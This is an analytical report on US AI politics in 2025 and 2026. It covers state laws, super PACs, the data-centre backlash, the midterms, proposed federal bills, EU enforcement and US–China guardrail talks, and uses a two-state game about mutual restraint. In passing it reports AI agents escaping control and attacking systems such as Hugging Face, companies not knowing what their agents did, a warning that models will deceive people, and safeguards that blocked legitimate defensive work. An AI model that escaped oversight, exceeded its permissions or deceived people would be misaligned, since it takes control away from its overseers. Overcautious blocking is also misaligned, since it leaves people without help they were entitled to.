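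States meanwhile kept passing AI laws. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. A month later Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, a lighter version of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it omits the earlier bill's yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most powerful models, followed in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Those changes brought it closer to California's law.

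A few determined legislators probably mattered more to the laws on frontier AI than public pressure did. Scott Wiener wrote both of the California bills, and Alex Bores co-wrote New York's. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against the influence of AI money and won his state senate primary in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

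### Super PACs for and against regulation

Most of the AI industry's money for shaping these laws went through two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million, though a spokesman told CNBC that the money could pay only for educating the public.

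The two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. Both support some safeguards, particularly for children. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who helps run Public First, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Hochul weakened it, but still spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress because he had wanted a stronger version.

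That contest, the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, became the most famous AI race of the year. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. The result shows almost nothing about what voters think of AI, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht admires, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him. Calvin favours regulation and has reason to read the result this way, but the attacks certainly made Bores better known.

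Leading the Future also lost some of its donors over the campaign against Bores. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
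| Candidates who had won primaries by early July | 25 of 28, with two still to vote | 10 of 11 |
| Spending by the November election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a better record in November mostly because of where it spent its money. Many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. The most its allies spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to defend Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

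The network's spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. That may be true soon after the election, but the industry needs far less support to block a bill than campaigners need to pass one, so the support of even a few grateful senators could justify the spending.

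### The revolt against data centres

A data centre can affect neighbours who never use AI. It needs a lot of electricity, and if the local utility spreads the cost of new power lines across all its customers, residents may pay for capacity they don't use. Many data centres also use a lot of local water, which worries farmers and ranchers in dry states.

Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed 16 projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), they blocked or delayed another 17, worth $98 billion. The number of projects blocked or delayed per month roughly quadrupled, although companies were also building far more data centers, which gave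 people more to oppose.

That November, two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility, the first statewide posts their party had won in a Georgia state election in nearly two decades. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said that voters cared most about affordability, with data centres "a very close second".

By August 2026 politicians in both parties were changing their positions. Governor Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centres in New York, and governors elsewhere stopped giving new projects a sales tax exemption, according to Boston 25 News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*. In Ohio both candidates for governor offered some form of moratorium. According to Helhoski's *Data Centers Are a Potent, Bipartisan Battleground in the Midterms*, their conditions were very similar, and both wanted companies,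 not other customers, to pay for the electricity supply.

### Abbott's reversal and the White House accord

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, went from promoting AI development to restricting data centres. In 2025 he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as he sought re-election, he told regulators to protect residents from higher bills and promised to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. He then announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found some permits were still going out, and that the state had to shut down its automatic approval system.

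This is good evidence that pressure can change an elected official's position, because Abbott had championed the industry and had no other obvious reason to turn on it months before an election. It is weaker evidence that pressure changes policy, since permits continued for a while and his promised laws had to wait until the next year. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a real moratorium and beat him. The campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist, thinks an earlier and stronger change might have helped Abbott but doubts it would have saved him.

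Trump changed his position much less. In August he wrote that only places that wanted to end up "backwards and poor" should refuse data centres. On 29 September, five weeks before the vote, he signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

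Trump may have wanted to reassure voters before the election, but the summer's hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings explain the accord at least as well. The companies could also have signed it to make a law seem unnecessary. Nobody can enforce the accord, so it is poor evidence that public pressure changed federal policy.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 4 December they had 260 House seats and the Republicans had 173. Republicans were favoured to win the other two, in Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December. Democrats will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30. Early reports give lower totals because recounts took a month.

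In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said AI data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Some accounts say the question covered both AI and data centres. 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

Local ballot measures restricting data centres won almost everywhere. In the fullest count, by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, 44 of 47 measures in 12 states had passed, one had failed and two were still undecided (Associated Press, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). The measures won by an average of 49 percentage points, according to *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026), and passed in both strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California. The one failure was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people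 where a data centre was already under way and local leaders warned of lost revenue.

The local measures were mostly in small places. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union counted 265,967 votes on all of them together, 77% of them for restrictions. That is fewer votes than were cast in a single Minnesota House race. People in towns that put data centres on the ballot were also likely to be angry about them already.

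### How many votes AI changed

Data centres were probably one of several complaints that helped Democrats, and a fairly minor one. In the Associated Press' voter poll, about a quarter of voters considered data centres crucial, but far more gave high importance to government corruption or the cost of living. Cyprus Mail's *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026) attributes the landslide to frustration with Trump's handling of the economy and to his war against Iran, which had pushed up petrol prices. Democrats gained seats across the country, including in places with no data centre nearby.

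People who call an issue crucial haven't necessarily changed their vote because of it. Trish reports that of the 56% of voters who called data centres a crucial or major factor, about two-thirds were Democrats and about a third were Republicans. Most of those Democrats would have voted Democratic anyway. The Republicans' votes could have changed more results, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that although most Republicans opposed a local data centre, they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

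Newsweek tried to connect the election results to politicians' records on AI in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). It had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost (87%) were boosters. It gave the share among defeated Republican senators as 60%, although it counted only two of the five as boosters. It apparently reached 60% by adding Graham because of the AI money behind her.

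The 87% means very little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 members chosen at random would include about 13 boosters (0.85 × 15 ≈ 12.8). Members in closely divided districts were also more likely to lose, regardless of their views on AI. Newsweek's count adjusts for neither problem, and it left out the Republicans whose defeats became known later.

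Slade and colleagues' count has a similar weakness. They found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. To show that supporting a moratorium helped candidates win, they would also need to count the candidates who supported one and lost, and the Democrats who won without supporting one. In a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, almost any position popular among Democrats would have had many winning supporters.

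A better test compares voters who live near data centres with similar voters who live far from them. The Economist attempted this before the election, and Hindustan Times republished the analysis as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*. The Economist matched almost 150,000 survey respondents to their nearest data centre and used a model to adjust for demographic differences. Until May, living within two kilometres of a data centre made little difference to how people planned to vote. After that, Democratic support rose from 54% to 61% among people living that close, and from 53% to 55% nationally. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 17% of those near a data centre had moved to the Democrats, compared with 6% elsewhere.

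The extra rise of five points is the best evidence that data centres changed votes, and its timing fits the growth of the controversy. However, companies don't choose sites at random. The model adjusted for who lived near data centres, but that would not remove every local influence, such as a popular candidate or a sharp rise in regional electricity prices. Respondents were also saying how they intended to vote, and some may have voted differently.

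Even if the whole difference is real, it can't explain the landslide. Suppose 3% of voters live within two kilometres of a data centre. An extra five points among them would raise the Democrats' national share by 0.15 points (0.03 × 5). This could have mattered in Minnesota's first district, but not in most other races. The Democrat won that district by 317 votes out of about 326,000 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). But the comparison would miss voters who live far from a data centre and blame the industry for their electricity bills, so the true effect could be larger.

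As of early December, nobody seems to have published an analysis of the election results that controls for both party and district. Researchers could compare Republican candidates who supported data centres with those who opposed them, in districts that had voted for Trump by similar margins. If the supporters' vote share fell further, the claim that the issue lost Republicans seats would be much stronger.

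A few politicians won their races even though they had supported a data centre or not opposed one. Holzman reports in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* that voters in McCracken County, Kentucky, re-elected a local leader who had welcomed a large project. His opponent also supported the project but wanted more benefits for the community. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore beat a primary challenger who had attacked him for not opposing a huge data centre.

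Politicians may respond to the issue anyway, because they act on what they believe about voters. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Carson says the result will force candidates in both parties to take a critical position on technology by 2028. If later research shows that data centres changed few votes, politicians could become less worried about the issue.

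### From data centres to frontier AI

Campaigners who fear a loss of control over AI need some of this anger to extend to how companies develop their most powerful models. Some evidence suggests that it could. In the CBS exit poll, a majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and they opposed local data centres, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Steinhauser, who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres have come to represent people's fear that AI will replace them, as well as their anger about energy prices.

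Opposition to data centres only partly overlaps with concern about AI, however. In NBC's poll, about two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, while 76% opposed a local data centre, so at least roughly 9% of voters opposed a data centre without holding that view of AI. Many of the other opponents may hold both views and still care mostly about their water supply.

The proposals that followed the election mostly address these local complaints. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the Wisconsin governorship, had opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him on it. After winning, he was considering rules that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use, win a community's support and cover their own energy costs. OpenAI responded to the election with new commitments to the communities where it builds. None of these rules or commitments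 would restrict which models a company can train.

Moratoriums on data centre construction are more relevant to frontier AI because developers need enormous amounts of computing power. If enough states stopped construction, training could become slower and more expensive. But a local ban may only move construction elsewhere, and Morgan Stanley expects the country to split into areas that accept data centres and areas that don't. Existing centres would also keep running.

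The connection is clearer among the people who won. William Lawrence, a new member of the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, also from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and stop AI systems from designing more capable ones. Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills, is also entering the House. Voters who are angry about electricity bills can therefore elect people who worry about extinction, which partly answers Leicht's fear that everyday grievances would push safety aside. But these members will have less public pressure to rely on if their voters lose interest once the local project is cancelled.

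In December a new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign to build public pressure for a halt to all frontier AI development. The campaign cost at least $1 million and was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement. It is too early to know whether the people who voted against data centres will join.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Politicians are much more divided over data centres than voters are. On Newsweek's five-point scale, Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Among voters, the mid-2026 Annenberg survey found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed having data centres in their communities. The gap was wider in a New York Times/Siena poll about construction in general, which 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed. Democrats also outspent Republicans by more than three to one on television advertisements about data centres,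 and they will probably use the message again if they win with it.

AI safety has so far been less partisan than data centres. Newsweek found that lawmakers from the two parties held similar views on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a joint bill that would make AI companies liable when their agents hack someone. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month. Leicht's prediction of polarisation has largely come true for data centres, at least in Congress, but not for frontier safety.

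That could change if Republicans who support safety rules have to choose between those rules and Trump. He sees the industry as essential to competing with China and to the stock market. Yet some Republicans now doubt that his message works. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to. She offered no figures, but if she is right, the most obvious argument against AI rules is weaker with voters than the industry had hoped.

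### Congress after the election

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and by early December its members had many proposals but no agreement on which to pass. The most important for frontier AI may be the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use would address Leicht's worry about models that companies never release.

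Democrats may now want a stronger version of the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law required an audit every two years, for example, a state could still require one every year. Leading the Future wants a single national standard. Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House, said in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", so the disagreement behind the 99 to 1 vote was still unresolved.

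Other bills go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Democrats also disagreed over which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, had left open creating a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because they would lose authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.

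Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto any bill that passed. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives.

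Republicans have already joined Democrats on household electricity costs. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, direct regulators to protect households from the costs of powering data centres. The vote was procedural, and some of the senators who backed it may oppose the final text. No frontier AI safety bill seems to have faced a comparable vote, so it isn't clear how many Republicans would defy Trump over one.

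## Whether one country's AI standard can bind its rivals

A frontier AI law that survived Trump's veto would still bind only companies within reach of American courts. Laboratories in China could carry on as before, and an American developer that obeyed the law might fall behind them. Supporters of the law would therefore need a way to extend its standard to competitors abroad.

A country can most easily bind competitors within its own borders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so one federal law could make all of them test their models before release, and none would lose customers to the others by complying. The law would do nothing about competitors under another government.

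A country can influence foreign competitors by letting them sell in its market only if they meet its standard. European customers had this kind of power over GM wheat, but such power works only on companies that want the sales.

Under a reciprocal agreement such as the test ban, each government restrains its own side on condition that the other does the same, so each has to know whether the other is complying.

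Stigma can work without a law or treaty. If enough people regard a practice as shameful, a government or company that continues it may lose allies, customers or staff. But these losses are often small, and they happen only if other people find out about the practice.

### A two-state game

An invented game shows when these routes should work. Two states, Home and Rival, each choose whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. Each state gets 3 points if both restrain their companies and 1 if both let them race. If only one lets its companies race, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows one state's points under three rules.

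| Rule | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| It loses 2 points whenever it races | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| It loses 2 points only if it races alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Without a penalty, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points they would get if neither raced.

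Suppose that Home's voters win a law that costs Home 2 points whenever it races. Home now restrains, because restraint gives it 3 points instead of 2 if Rival restrains, and 0 instead of −1 if Rival races. Rival faces no penalty, so it races and gets 4 points, leaving Home with 0. Home's voters got the policy they wanted, but they are worse off than if there were no law and both states raced.

If both states have such a law, both restrain and get 3 points each. Home can also get this result without help from Rival's voters by keeping its own law and imposing a 2-point trade penalty on Rival if it races. Rival then gets 3 points for restraint and 2 for racing, so it restrains. The penalty has to exceed the 1 point Rival gains by racing while Home restrains, and a country with a small market may not be able to impose one that large.

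Voters might also punish their government only for racing while the other state restrains. The game then has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because a state that switches alone drops from 3 points to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. If Home thinks that Rival will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p points on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Home should therefore restrain only if p is more than one half.

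Verification raises that probability and makes the penalty more credible. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, a 2-point penalty reduces a cheat's average payoff by 1 point. Racing alone is then worth 3 points, the same as restraint.

Real governments have more options than this. They choose repeatedly, so they can later punish a government that cheats, and a state with a long lead may be able to slow down without losing it.

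### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to use market access to apply an AI standard to foreign companies. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

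A fine may not be enough to deter a large developer. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI services a year, a fifth of them in Europe. Its maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and it might accept that risk if skipping a test put it months ahead of its competitors. Losing the European market would cost it $10 billion in sales every year. The Commission's power to restrict access therefore probably matters more than its power to fine.

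So far the EU has mostly asked developers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, both of which the AI Act requires.

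The office had also just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's hacking incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

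In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. American companies are answering to a foreign regulator, which is some evidence that a standard can affect companies abroad. The evidence would be stronger if a company delayed or changed a model because of the Act.

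The Act may not cover the models that worry campaigners most. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, not to those that companies are still testing. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act on an unreleased model only after it had escaped.

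The EU has set higher penalties for a more familiar harm, AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented. A ban on systems that make them took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That day the Commission asked Google and Apple what they were doing to keep such apps out of their stores. A foreign developer can ignore the ban, but it would struggle to find customers without an app store. A laboratory that uses a dangerous model internally doesn't depend on any similar intermediary.

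Market access gives the EU less influence over Chinese developers with few European customers, and none over a military programme. Using that influence could also be expensive for Europe if Washington retaliated with tariffs. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tensions.

### Companies that ask for limits

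Some of the companies these rules would restrain have asked for shared limits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first of these measures on its own and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

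Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building systems that let governments verify each other's promises. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race.

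These endorsements are what we would expect from the game. A company that would prefer everyone to slow down has good reason to say so, and saying so doesn't put it behind. Each company also promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for a law, which is a more meaningful concession. Amodei and Altman may also have commercial motives, since well-funded companies could meet demanding safety rules more easily than smaller competitors. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubts that the industry needs to slow down.

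Their appeal gives campaigners a useful argument, because politicians can no longer claim that the whole industry opposes limits. But companies can withdraw a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. A law would remove that temptation among American companies, but not between the United States and China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails", as Wang noted. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI.

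Trump seemed to want less. On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words but called the technology "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

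Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen, and told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation.

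The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

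TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which actions count as major. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles, but it would be much harder to tell a commander who considers a machine's advice from one who approves everything it recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine.

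The channel for reporting incidents is more practical, but a government can report only what it knows. If companies don't always know what their agents have done, an honest government could fail to report an attack and later look dishonest. Still, if each side regularly reported incidents that embarrassed it, the other would have more reason to trust it, which would provide a little of the assurance that the game requires.

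The American public may have had some influence on these talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, less than three weeks after his party's election defeat. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him and noted that he was also under pressure over technology outages. But the talks had begun months before the election, and Bessent had already become involved in AI policy because banks were frightened.

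Wang expects American negotiators to come to the talks under pressure from an open debate, while Chinese negotiators bring a single state position. That resembles the version of the game in which only Home faces a penalty for racing. If American voters seem likely to restrain their companies anyway, Beijing has less reason to offer anything in return.

### How much Chinese warnings are worth

China's leaders might accept limits on AI without public pressure if they feared losing control of it. In July 2026 MIRI, the institute Soares leads, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of warnings by Chinese officials and scientists.

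In the memo, Xi calls for measures to "forestall loss of control", and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warns against "reckless competition among countries". Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warns that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. His colleague Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

Such beliefs could change the payoffs, because a state gets 4 points for racing alone only if it can control what it builds. If leaders thought winning would probably end in disaster and was worth only 2 points, they would hold back whenever they expected the other side to, even without a penalty. Trump has sounded less worried. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

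MIRI wants governments to cooperate on AI and chose quotations that make cooperation look possible. The quotations show that Chinese leaders have heard the argument for cooperation, but not that they would give anything up for it. China's government wants AI in nearly every part of the country's economy by 2030.

Talking about safety also suits Beijing's other aims. In July it launched an international AI organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as criticism of American controls on chip exports.

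The warnings may be more useful for creating stigma. A government that has repeatedly promised to keep AI under human control would be embarrassed if one of its systems escaped and attacked another country. But the embarrassment would depend on foreigners tracing the attack, because Chinese censors could limit what people in China learned about it.

### The risk of handing China the lead

The usual objection to an American standard is that China would take the lead while American companies complied. The game supports this objection, since a state that restrains itself while its rival does not gets the lowest score. Bessent adds that American laboratories need their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

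The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of how one side's caution can help the other. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he had an interest in telling this story, but it shows that badly designed safeguards can send even American AI companies' victims to a Chinese competitor.

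The competitive risk of a standard depends on the size of the American lead. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If so, a few months of extra testing would be unlikely to let China overtake the United States. But China may be less far behind in models than in chips, particularly when its companies can rent computing power abroad. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals.

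Export controls don't give China a reason to restrain its companies, because the controls apply either way. In the game, taking 2 points from Rival in every case leaves it with 1 point for restraint and 2 for racing alone, so it still races. The controls may slow China down, but to reward restraint, Washington would have to offer to relax them. Xi wants them relaxed, but more chips would also help China race if the agreement failed.

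Companies could also respond to strict rules by moving their data centres abroad. This is a serious problem for a local construction ban, but a smaller one for a law that applies to a company wherever its computers are. To escape such a law, an American developer would have to move its headquarters as well, and perhaps leave many of its staff and investors behind.

On 20 November, Trump said that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. He wanted to keep the investment at home and gave few details of how he would enforce the ban. If enforced, it would also make it harder for companies to avoid a future safety law by building abroad.

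### Slower development, but faster than China

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but in the September 2026 CBS News survey, most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

These views are compatible if both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead, but they are hard to reconcile with the United States slowing down alone. Americans in the 1950s made the same distinction about nuclear testing.

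Working with other countries on AI has less support than a mutual halt to testing had. In May 2026 Fox News found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, a difference well within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Voters under 30 were evenly divided, and those 65 and over preferred coordination by nine points. The question didn't mention China or specify whether other countries would accept the same limits, so the results can't show how many people would support a reciprocal agreement.

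*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a larger survey on what kind of agreement people would prefer. It covered 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India in the summer of 2024. Each respondent compared pairs of proposed agreements that varied at random in how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal, how governments would enforce it and what it covered. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

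People most strongly preferred agreements among many countries. They also preferred the UN to lead and strongly supported some forms of enforcement. The US–China talks have none of these features. Respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their main concerns about AI, but they were keener on agreements about personal data. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect governments to be more effective at protecting data.

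This is encouraging for campaigners who want an international agreement, especially because the six countries account for more than three-quarters of global investment in AI. But the main task was to choose between agreements, which is weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice for one. Chinese respondents also knew that their government officially supports global rules on AI led by the UN, and some may have given the answer they thought was safe. Researchers would learn more by asking people in both countries whether they would still accept limits if inspectors could catch only some of the cheating.
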